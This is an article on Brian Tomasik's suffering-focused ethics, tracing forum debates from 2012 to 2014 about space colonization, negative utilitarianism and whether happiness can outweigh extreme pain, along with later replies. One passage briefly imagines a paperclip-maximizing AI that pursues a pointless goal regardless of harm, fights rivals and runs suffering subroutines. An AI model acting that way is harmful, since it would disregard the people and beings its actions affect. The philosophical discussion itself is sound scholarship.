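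One remedy was a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single authority powerful enough to end this competition. It would make human control of the future more likely, but Tomasik was not sure that this would reduce suffering. An AI with alien goals would simulate animals or people only when this served those goals, for example in scientific research, and he wrote that "Simulating paperclips doesn't hurt anyone". Humans might also simulate animals or people for beauty, entertainment or interest in their ancestors, and simulated cavemen and their prey would suffer. Humans would also tend to simulate minds like their own, which are more likely to be capable of suffering.

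He therefore preferred to improve human values, especially by spreading concern for wild animals and for digital minds that don't look or act like people. He could describe this as reducing existential risk, since Bostrom's definition includes outcomes in which humanity survives but most of the potential good is lost.

### Shulman's rebuttal

Shulman posted a detailed rebuttal on 8 December 2012, and Tomasik answered it the same day. The rebuttal made Tomasik think the future was more likely to be good by the standards of people who minded extreme pain less than he did, but he said that most of Shulman's points made no difference to negative or negative-leaning utilitarians.

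He explained this with his own exchange rate, under which he would accept one minute of burning at the stake only in return for thousands of years of happy life. A thousand years is about 500 million minutes, so for him one minute of burning outweighed at least that many happy minutes. Given what he knew, he thought the expected amounts of happiness and suffering in the future were much closer, probably within a few orders of magnitude of each other.

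Suppose, for example, that the future contains 1,000 minutes of happiness for every minute of suffering. If all the suffering were as bad as burning, it would outweigh the happiness by about 500,000 to one. Most of it would surely be milder, but the future would still be bad on balance if one minute of suffering in 500,000 were as bad as burning, even if the rest counted no more than an equal time of happiness. A classical utilitarian with a low exchange rate could accept the same forecast and consider the future excellent.

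Tomasik agreed elsewhere that, at most people's exchange rates, the expected happiness of the future might be 2 to 50 times the expected suffering. He jokingly called those rates "insane", because they meant accepting a minute of medieval torture in return for a few days or weeks of good life. A week has about 10,000 minutes, so his own rate was at least 50,000 times higher.

In a separate blog post that year, Shulman argued that a given amount of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain, a claim Knutsson (2017) explains in a reply. If so, the balance would depend on what future beings wanted to produce, which is what Tomasik hoped to influence.

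Tomasik made a more modest argument to classical utilitarians. Even if they expected the future to be good, money might achieve more by improving its values and policies than by ensuring that it happened. This argument doesn't depend on a high exchange rate, but it requires evidence that people today can influence values that far ahead, and he had little.

### The estimate of 75%

By mid-March 2013, Tomasik put the chance that colonizing space would be bad at about 70%, and wrote that if he had to choose immediately, he would press a button to prevent it. He did not conclude that efforts to prevent extinction were harmful. He reasoned that most wars and disasters would not end civilization but could make the survivors more cruel, and that these survivors might later colonize space.

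He illustrated this with nuclear war. If good colonization is worth +1 and bad colonization −1, a 70% chance of the bad kind gives an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. He supposed a 0.4% chance of a war that would permanently halt technology. Preventing such a war allows colonization to go ahead, which lowers the expected value by 0.004 × 0.4 = 0.0016. But a war that civilization survives is more likely, at 16%. If such a war makes the future 5% worse, and the chance of colonization is 20%, preventing it raises the expected value by 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0016, which cancels out the loss.

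Tomasik admitted that he had chosen the numbers to give this result. The calculation also assumes that every future saved from a permanent halt leads to colonization. Applying his own 20% there would reduce the harm to 0.00032 and make preventing nuclear war clearly worthwhile. However, the benefit depends on his guess that war would make a spacefaring civilization 5% worse, which he based mainly on the observation that poorer and more chaotic societies were crueller in the past.

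On 19 March he added that further reading had made him less convinced by this argument and more worried that work to prevent extinction was causing astronomical suffering. Five days later he estimated about a 75% chance that space colonization would cause more suffering than it reduced.

A friend had asked him to explain the figure, so he compared the possible benefits and harms of colonization. Humans could send what Pearce called "cosmic rescue missions" to suffering animals on other planets. But nobody has found any such animals, environmentalists might want to leave them alone, and humans could probably bring life to more planets than already have it. Humans might also persuade aliens to stop running cruel simulations, but nobody knows whether aliens exist, whereas he thought that humans who colonized space would probably run simulations of their own.

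Tomasik also considered a "paperclip maximizer", a standard example of an AI that pursues a pointless goal regardless of the harm to others. He thought it was not obvious whether one would be better or worse than a friendly AI. It might seem harmless to a negative utilitarian because paperclips don't suffer, but he argued that a truly intelligent one would still do science, fight rivals and perhaps run subroutines that suffer.

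The 75% is a personal judgement, not the result of a model. It concerns only suffering, so someone could accept it and still support colonization because they think the extra happiness would be worth the extra suffering.

Another objection was that humanity should survive for the sake of "option value". People know very little now, but if humanity survives and later learns that spreading through space is bad, it can stop. Tomasik answered that this assumes future people would do the right thing. If they discovered a huge new source of computing power, he expected most of them to use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. He agreed that the question needed more research but thought that within a few decades it would be too late to act. His answer is strongest for people with unusual values like his. Someone who expects future people to share their values after careful thought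 has more reason to trust future people with the decision.

### The Foundational Research Institute and later arguments

Tomasik carried these ideas into his essays. *Omelas and Space Colonization* (Tomasik, 2013) compares supporters of space colonization to the citizens of Omelas, Ursula K. Le Guin's fictional city whose happiness depends on the endless misery of one child. He argued that the supporters likewise accept a risk of immense suffering for the sake of their utopia.

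In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2015) still held that colonization would probably increase suffering. He recommended making the future good if it happens rather than making sure that it happens, much as he had in December 2012. The essay also proposes reducing the risks of future suffering without opposing other people's dreams of space travel. That is more conciliatory than pressing a button to stop them, but it follows his March 2013 warning that hostility towards supporters of colonization would only hurt the cause of reducing suffering.

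He also co-founded the Foundational Research Institute in 2013. It became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, and he remains an adviser, according to the EA Forum's biography, *Brian Tomasik*. The mathematician Häggström (2016) considered the institute in some ways even further from mainstream thinking than Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Häggström used Tomasik as his example because Bostrom's work on colonization seemed to assume it would be good.

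The term s-risk, meaning a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, became common after the Felicifia threads. By 2018, academics were using it in debates about space. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the writer Phil Torres, accepts that any strategy for humanity's future in space should consider s-risks. But it rejects Torres's picture of a galaxy full of conflict and warns that such scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

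Tomasik's doubt about human control also persists in later writing. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding agrees that preventing horrific futures under AI control is urgent but thinks that human control carries worst-case risks too. One of his reasons is that competition is likely in both cases, for which he cites Tomasik's work from 2013.

In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2022) points out that any effort to secure a long happy future also raises the chance of a long miserable one, since it may prevent extinction without improving people's lives. If such an effort adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a happy future and 0.1 to the chance of an equally large miserable one, it is worthwhile for anyone who counts the misery less than nine times as heavily as the happiness, and harmful for anyone who counts it more heavily.

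On the other side, *Puzzles for everyone* criticises the view that creating happy lives has no positive value, because it implies that a future utopia would be no better than a lifeless rock. This is a serious difficulty for people who give new happy lives no weight. It has less force against Tomasik's position of December 2012, because he did give them weight, though he still thought a thousand years of happiness could not make up for a minute of burning at the stake.

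## Can happiness outweigh extreme suffering? The 2013 debate

In *Am I NLU or NU?*, posted on 23 March 2013, Tomasik (2013) asked the forum to help him classify his own ethics. He had called himself a negative-leaning utilitarian, believing that enough happiness could outweigh even extreme suffering. But when he imagined drowning in lava for a day with his sense of pain intact, he would not accept it in exchange for any number of days in heaven, which is the answer a negative utilitarian would give.

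A calculation by Hedonic Treader had helped prompt the question. It assumed a 10% chance that someone invents a device giving pleasure a tenth as intense as agony, and that people would use it 5,000 times as often as anyone feels agony. The expected pleasure would then be 0.1 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 50 times the agony. The calculation answers the question only if pleasure and agony of equal intensity have equal weight, which Tomasik doubted.

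### Four intuitions that cannot all be true

Tomasik listed four things he was inclined to believe:

- Linearity: suffering and happiness count in proportion to how long they last and how many minds feel them.
- Continuity: for any intensity of suffering, there is a slightly lower intensity that would be worse in large enough amounts.
- Small pains: enough happiness can make up for the ordinary pains of life, such as nausea or waking to an alarm clock.
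- Hell: no amount of happiness can make up for a day in hell.

To see the conflict, suppose that ten days of burning at any temperature are worse than one day at a temperature 0.1 degrees higher. One day in lava at 1,000 degrees is then less bad than ten days at 999.9, which are less bad than 100 days at 999.8. Getting down to 50 degrees takes (1,000 − 50) ÷ 0.1 = 9,500 steps, so the day in lava is less bad than 10⁹⁵⁰⁰ days at 50 degrees. If a day at 50 degrees is a small pain and N happy days make up for it, then by linearity N × 10⁹⁵⁰⁰ happy days, an absurdly large but finite number, make up for all of those days and therefore for the day in lava.

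Tomasik had used a chain like this himself in June 2012, in the thread opened by Hutch. He started with two minutes at 1,548 °C, lowered the temperature one degree at a time, multiplying the minutes by ten at each step, and arrived at 2 × 10¹⁵⁰⁰ minutes at 48 °C. Two minutes at 48 °C sounded bearable to him, so he concluded that some amount of pleasure would outweigh burning at the stake. Nine months later he knew of no flaw in the chain but could no longer accept the conclusion.

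The chain has a gap because it needs steps of a fixed size, while continuity as Tomasik worded it guarantees only that some slightly lower intensity exists each time. The steps could shrink from 0.1 degrees to 0.05, then 0.025 and so on, so that the chain never gets below 999.8 degrees. Every pain above that point could then outrank every pain at or below it without violating continuity. But this requires infinitely many intensities. If continuity holds and a brain, with its finite number of neurons, can produce only finitely many intensities, a chain that always moves down must reach the bottom. Tomasik mentioned the finiteness of brains as a reason to doubt continuity, since one neuron might conceivably make the difference between ordinary pain and hell.

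Tomasik refused to give up linearity. When a member called amc asked what was wrong with valuing numbers logarithmically, he answered that the badness of a murder would then depend on how many murders had already happened. On a natural-log scale, going from one murder to two adds about 0.7, while going from a billion to a billion and one adds about a billionth.

An essay Tomasik dated the same day, *Three types of negative utilitarianism* (2013), names three views, each of which results from dropping a different intuition. Dropping the intuition about small pains leads to pure negative utilitarianism, which holds that no suffering is worth any happiness. Dropping continuity leads to a threshold above which suffering has lexical priority. Dropping the intuition about hell leaves negative-leaning utilitarianism. Tomasik didn't know which view he held, but thought it hardly mattered because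 all three recommend roughly the same actions.

### Finite pain and a picosecond in hell

Hedonic Treader told Tomasik to drop hell from the argument, reasoning that neurons encode the intensity of pain in their firing rates, which are finite, so the badness of pain should be finite too. Tomasik replied that people may assign whatever numbers they like to experiences. He granted that neurons being finite was some reason to treat hell as finitely bad, but thought that a strong enough intuition could override it. Hedonic Treader compared this to counting only what happens on Tuesdays and scheduling all the torture for Friday.

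The objection is weaker than it seems, because a finite firing rate gives a finite physical quantity but doesn't determine how much happiness, if any, that quantity is worth. Tomasik's answer proves too much, since it could be used to defend any assignment of value, including the Tuesday rule. He accepted that his view was arbitrary and denied only that it was incoherent.

Arepo tried to bargain by offering Tomasik a thousand years of bliss for one picosecond (a trillionth of a second) in hell. Afterwards, Tomasik could choose oblivion or accept another picosecond in exchange for as much bliss as he liked. If he took the first offer, Arepo wrote, "now we're just negotiating terms". A day contains 8.64 × 10¹⁶ picoseconds, so at a thousand years each, a day in hell would require 8.64 × 10¹⁹ years of bliss. More generally, if some finite amount of bliss is enough to compensate for each picosecond,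 then a finite amount is enough for the whole day.

Tomasik answered that a picosecond is too short for the brain to experience anything. He said he would need a decent fraction of a second to work out what was happening, and he would refuse that too, even for a thousand blissful years. Hedonic Treader said he would work very hard to get such a deal. Tomasik's refusal is consistent, but it doesn't show that he would refuse any amount of happiness, because a negative-leaning utilitarian with a high enough exchange rate would also turn down a thousand years. Arepo had kept the number of years small so that Tomasik could grasp it.

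Humphrey Schneider questioned whether such offers matter to ethics. Tomasik accepted empty individualism, the view that a person at each moment is in effect a separate individual. On that view, someone who agrees to a day in hell in return for a reward is sacrificing other people to benefit others still, so what they would accept for "themselves" is no guide to ethics. Tomasik thought it was still a decent guide, much as in the Golden Rule.

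### An ordinal scale and a threshold

On 7 April Tomasik passed on a suggestion from Facebook for writing a lexical ranking as a formula. The formula assigns each intensity of suffering a whole number i, and the badness of k organisms suffering at that intensity is k × ωⁱ, where ω is the first infinite ordinal, a number larger than every whole number.

Multiplying ordinals in a different order can give a different result, and k × ω equals ω, so under the formula as he gave it a million victims would count the same as one. The factors should be reversed, to ωⁱ × k. Two victims are then worse than one, and a single victim at level 5 is worse than any number at level 4. But this goes well beyond the hell intuition, because every level now outranks the one below it, so one bad headache would be worse than any number of slightly milder ones. The formula also leaves out happiness, which was what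 the debate was about.

On 2 May, Tomasik made a more modest proposal, that perhaps only suffering beyond a certain threshold has lexical priority. Being roasted in a brazen bull would be beyond it, but headaches and pinpricks would not, so he could still accept a headache in return for enough pleasure. About an hour later he doubted this. He would give up an unimaginably large number of happy days to avoid a day in hell, because missing them would be no great loss. But he might not accept the same number of days with a headache to avoid it, since that would be "pretty unbearable". He reasoned that if enough headaches could be worse than hell, headaches belonged on the same scale as hell, and the natural place for the threshold was zero, the point between feeling bad and feeling good.

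A cutoff at zero preserves linearity, continuity and the view that happiness can't outweigh hell. It gives up the view that happiness can outweigh small pains, which invites the standard objection that a pinprick would outweigh heaven. Tomasik had already answered this objection in his opening post. He didn't think a pinprick was very bad, but he thought that heaven, though wonderful for those in it, "isn't morally good", so nothing is lost if nobody creates it.

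His reason for withdrawing the threshold is weaker than it looks. He imagined one person facing an eternity of headaches, and despair at that prospect is a worse kind of suffering than a headache. In March 2014 he made the same point about dust specks, noting that anyone who imagines agreeing to a vast number of them also imagines the drudgery of sitting through them. If the headaches were spread over different people, one each, nobody would feel that despair. On a linear view the total would be the same, but the question was whether such pains add up to something worse than hell.

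### Stafforini and the debunking argument

Stafforini joined in less than an hour after the retreat. He considered the continuity argument decisive and asked why someone who accepts one critical level shouldn't accept many. But he was more interested in why people he respected found the view attractive at all, and took his explanation from Shulman.

Tomasik later summarised Shulman's reasoning in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (2015). In a single moment, an animal can lose all its future offspring, but it can gain at most some chance of one pregnancy or a rise in status that may attract mates. Evolution would therefore be expected to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Stafforini argued that people who compare heaven with hell can remember or imagine terrible pain but no pleasure of similar strength. He thought their exchange rate between the two reflects this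 limit, and that they should correct for it.

Tomasik replied that an evolutionary explanation doesn't discredit an intuition, since evolution also explains why people dislike suffering. Stafforini agreed, and said he meant something narrower, that an explanation debunks a belief only if it also undermines the reasons for thinking the belief true. He imagined tasting two foods and deciding how much of one he would swap for the other, then learning that a drink had dulled his sense of sweetness before he tried one of them. He thought it would be silly to keep the old rate on the grounds that tastes are subjective, because he had set it on the assumption that he had tasted both foods properly.

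Tomasik called this a "nice example" but replied that he had been drinking this beverage all his life and always would. He borrowed a ranking from the researcher Paul Christiano, who was most comfortable accepting values that came from his biology, less comfortable with those from his childhood, and least comfortable with those due to his current blood sugar. Tomasik said that his aversion to extreme suffering came from his genes and was central to who he was. If a machine gave him so much pleasure that he came to think it worth going to hell for, he would regard the change as a loss of his goals, not as enlightenment. He expected Stafforini to feel the same about a machine that inflicted enough agony to convince Stafforini that no pleasure could compensate for it.

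Stafforini answered that many illusions are genetic and that nobody trusts them more for that reason. For example, people judge a past experience by roughly averaging its most intense moment and its end, and they neglect how long it lasted. Someone who learns of this bias tries to correct for it without first asking whether it is inherited. Tomasik's later replies in the thread don't address this example.

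He had also used the same kind of argument against other people in the 2012 thread, where he attributed most people's lower exchange rates partly to wishful thinking, optimism bias and rosy retrospection, the tendency to remember the past as better than it was. Bad memory could discredit his higher rate for the same reason. Tomasik could reply that he would keep his rate even with perfect information, but then his lava experiment would no longer be strong evidence, because it also depends on imagining an experience correctly.

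Stafforini's argument is also incomplete. It shows that Tomasik's sample of pleasures was unreliable, but not that a reliable one would change the result, or that a pleasure as intense as a given pain would matter as much.

### Can anyone measure pleasure against pain?

Much of the June 2013 exchange was about that last step. Tomasik treated the numbers as free parameters. Hutch had tested him on this in 2012 with a choice between two options. The first had ten people at −5 and ten at +10, for a total of 50. The second had twenty people at +1, for a total of 20. Tomasik agreed that one should maximise the total, but said that an experience Hutch scored as −1 might be −100 to him. With the pains rescored that way, the first option totals 100 − 5,000 = −4,900.

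Stafforini thought there was a fact to discover about how the intensity of a pain compares with that of a pleasure. People can say that one sound is about twice as loud as another, or that a red is as bright as a yellow, without caring about either. He cited the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose subjects made such estimates even across different senses. If people can compare sounds this way, they can plausibly compare two pains, and then a pain and a pleasure. A utilitarian who cares about how intense experiences are could hardly ignore how the two compare.

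Tomasik first claimed that calling one pain twice as intense as another could only be a moral judgement. Stafforini complained of "a moving target", and Tomasik then conceded that people can compare anything, even an apple and a rock, if they choose a measure. He called the matter a red herring, because no measure determines what people should care about.

Arepo had recognized how hard the problem was in the 2012 thread, where he imagined the smallest possible units of pleasure and pain and couldn't think of a way to show that they add up to zero. He thought this could be disastrous for utilitarianism as a scientific theory, and his only suggestion was to assume that they cancel out. Stevens's method doesn't solve this problem, because it might show that a pleasure and a pain feel equally strong, but not that they cancel out. Classical utilitarians need that further premise as much as Tomasik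 needs to deny it.

### Whether extreme pain is only more pain

The thread resumed in March 2014, when Tomasik wondered whether small pains are bad at all. He suggested that spilling coffee or sitting on a cold toilet seat might have a place "even in paradise", but stressed that he was only toying with the idea.

Ubuntu, another member, called this self-contradictory. Ubuntu argued that mild and extreme pain differ only in amount, like a raindrop and the Pacific Ocean, so if a lot of pain is bad, a little must be slightly bad. Happiness must then be good, because it is the opposite of suffering. Ubuntu added that people with a limitless imagination would lose the intuitions behind negative utilitarianism.

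Tomasik pointed out that the Pacific differs from a raindrop in more than size, since it is saltier and full of plankton. He argued that extreme pain can cause post-traumatic stress disorder, which mild pain does not, so the brain may be doing something different in kind. He also denied that everything has an opposite, since a scale can run from negative values up to zero and stop there. Ubuntu replied that all unpleasant states share their unpleasantness, and that a hedonist should care about nothing else. On 27 March Tomasik ended the discussion amicably, saying that they understood each other and were now arguing about what to call his view.

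His suggestion didn't remove the original conflict. He still thought that some everyday pains were bad, and guessed that the line fell between a dust speck and depression. The chain from the lava can stop at the mildest pain above that line. Either happiness can make up for that pain, and therefore for hell, or Tomasik must return to the cutoff at zero for every pain that counts.

### The sufferer's consent

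In the 2015 essay, Tomasik accepted more of the case for symmetry than he had on the forum. He thought it plausible that some possible mind could feel pleasure as intense as the pain of torture, but he still thought preventing the torture mattered more. He imagined a button that creates one tortured person and two blissful ones, with the bliss as intense as the torture, and found it obvious that nobody should press it. He guessed that at least half of people would agree, though he had no survey to support this.

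Tomasik also returned to the threshold. *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2013), had criticized several versions of negative utilitarianism. As Tomasik quotes him, Ord objected that a threshold makes one pain infinitely worse than another that is almost the same. Tomasik proposed a new way to place the threshold, based on consent. In his thought experiment, someone in pain can press a button to stop it, but will get a reward for carrying on. Happiness can make up for the pain if the person would choose to continue at every moment, but nothing can if at any moment they would give up all future happiness to make it stop. The threshold is therefore the intensity at which they would press the button.

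This explains why the line falls where it does, but the pains on either side of it still differ only slightly, so Ord's objection still applies in a weaker form. Tomasik himself noted that someone who gets no reward has no reason to consent even to a pinprick. He therefore suggested asking whether the sufferer would agree if all the world's future pleasures and pains were their own, but he admitted that one brain could hardly experience everything that humans and animals feel. He also saw that the rule could be reversed. A person in ecstasy might accept any amount of later suffering to make the pleasure last, and one could just as well defer to that person's judgment at that moment. His only argument against this was that siding with the person in agony fitted his emotions better.

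He returned to the debunking argument on his website, Reducing Suffering, in an essay from 2022 or later. He concedes there that his view probably comes from the contingent fact that he can imagine extreme suffering better than extreme happiness, but replies, "I am my contingent biases". Most people want the future to contain a variety of good things. They may want this only because boredom once helped their ancestors survive, but hearing that explanation doesn't make them stop wanting it.

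He also answers Shulman's claim that he would change his mind if he experienced extreme pleasure. He agrees that he might, but says that intense happiness consists largely of wanting it to continue, so the experience would alter his motives as well as inform him. He compares it to a pill that would make Gandhi want to murder, which Gandhi would refuse to take. This is a better answer to Stafforini than the one he gave in 2013, but the same argument applies to pain. Tomasik suspects that severe inflammation of the oesophagus in his teens contributed to his horror of suffering. If so, an experience has already altered his motives in the other direction.

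Tomasik never settled the question in the thread's title. The later essay leaves open whether it would take billions of years of happiness to make up for a minute of burning alive, or whether no amount would be enough. *Against Negative Utilitarianism* (2021) nevertheless names him as a defender of lexical thresholds. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, which takes the opposing side, lists his 2015 essay among the defences of similar views.

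### Later arguments about thresholds

In *The weight of suffering* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen showed that a threshold can follow from premises that don't mention one. One premise is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living. Another is that enough bad lives, even mildly bad ones, can outweigh any population of good lives. Mogensen also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

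Mogensen first derives from these assumptions that one tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad ones. If it were no worse than k of them, then m tortured lives would be no worse than m × k mildly bad ones, which the premise about torture rules out for some m. For any happy population, some number of mildly bad lives outweighs it. One tortured life is worse than all of those lives together, so it also outweighs the happy population, however large.

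Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, which seems to imply that extinction would be desirable, and thinks the argument may be a reason to reject one of its premises. The lava chain suggests that the premise to reject is the one about torture. Anyone who accepts a similar chain from tortured lives to mildly bad ones must deny that premise, and can then avoid the threshold.

In 2025 utilitarians were discussing a threshold without a sudden jump in the amount of happiness needed to make up for suffering. Suppose that suffering of intensity s needs 1/(10 − s) units of happiness to make up for it. That is 1 unit at an intensity of 9, 10 at 9.9 and 100 at 9.99, and at 10 no finite amount is enough. The smooth rise makes the threshold look less arbitrary. But one victim at 10 still counts for more than any number at 9.999, a comparison that critics already found hard to believe.

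People also still argue about whether small harms can add up to a large one. In March 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defended the claim in the title of *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, and posted a reply to commenters two days later. If the claim is right, it counts against a threshold between mild and extreme pain. It doesn't count against the cutoff at zero that Tomasik fell back on in May 2013, because a person can believe that dust specks add up to torture and still deny that happiness makes up for either.
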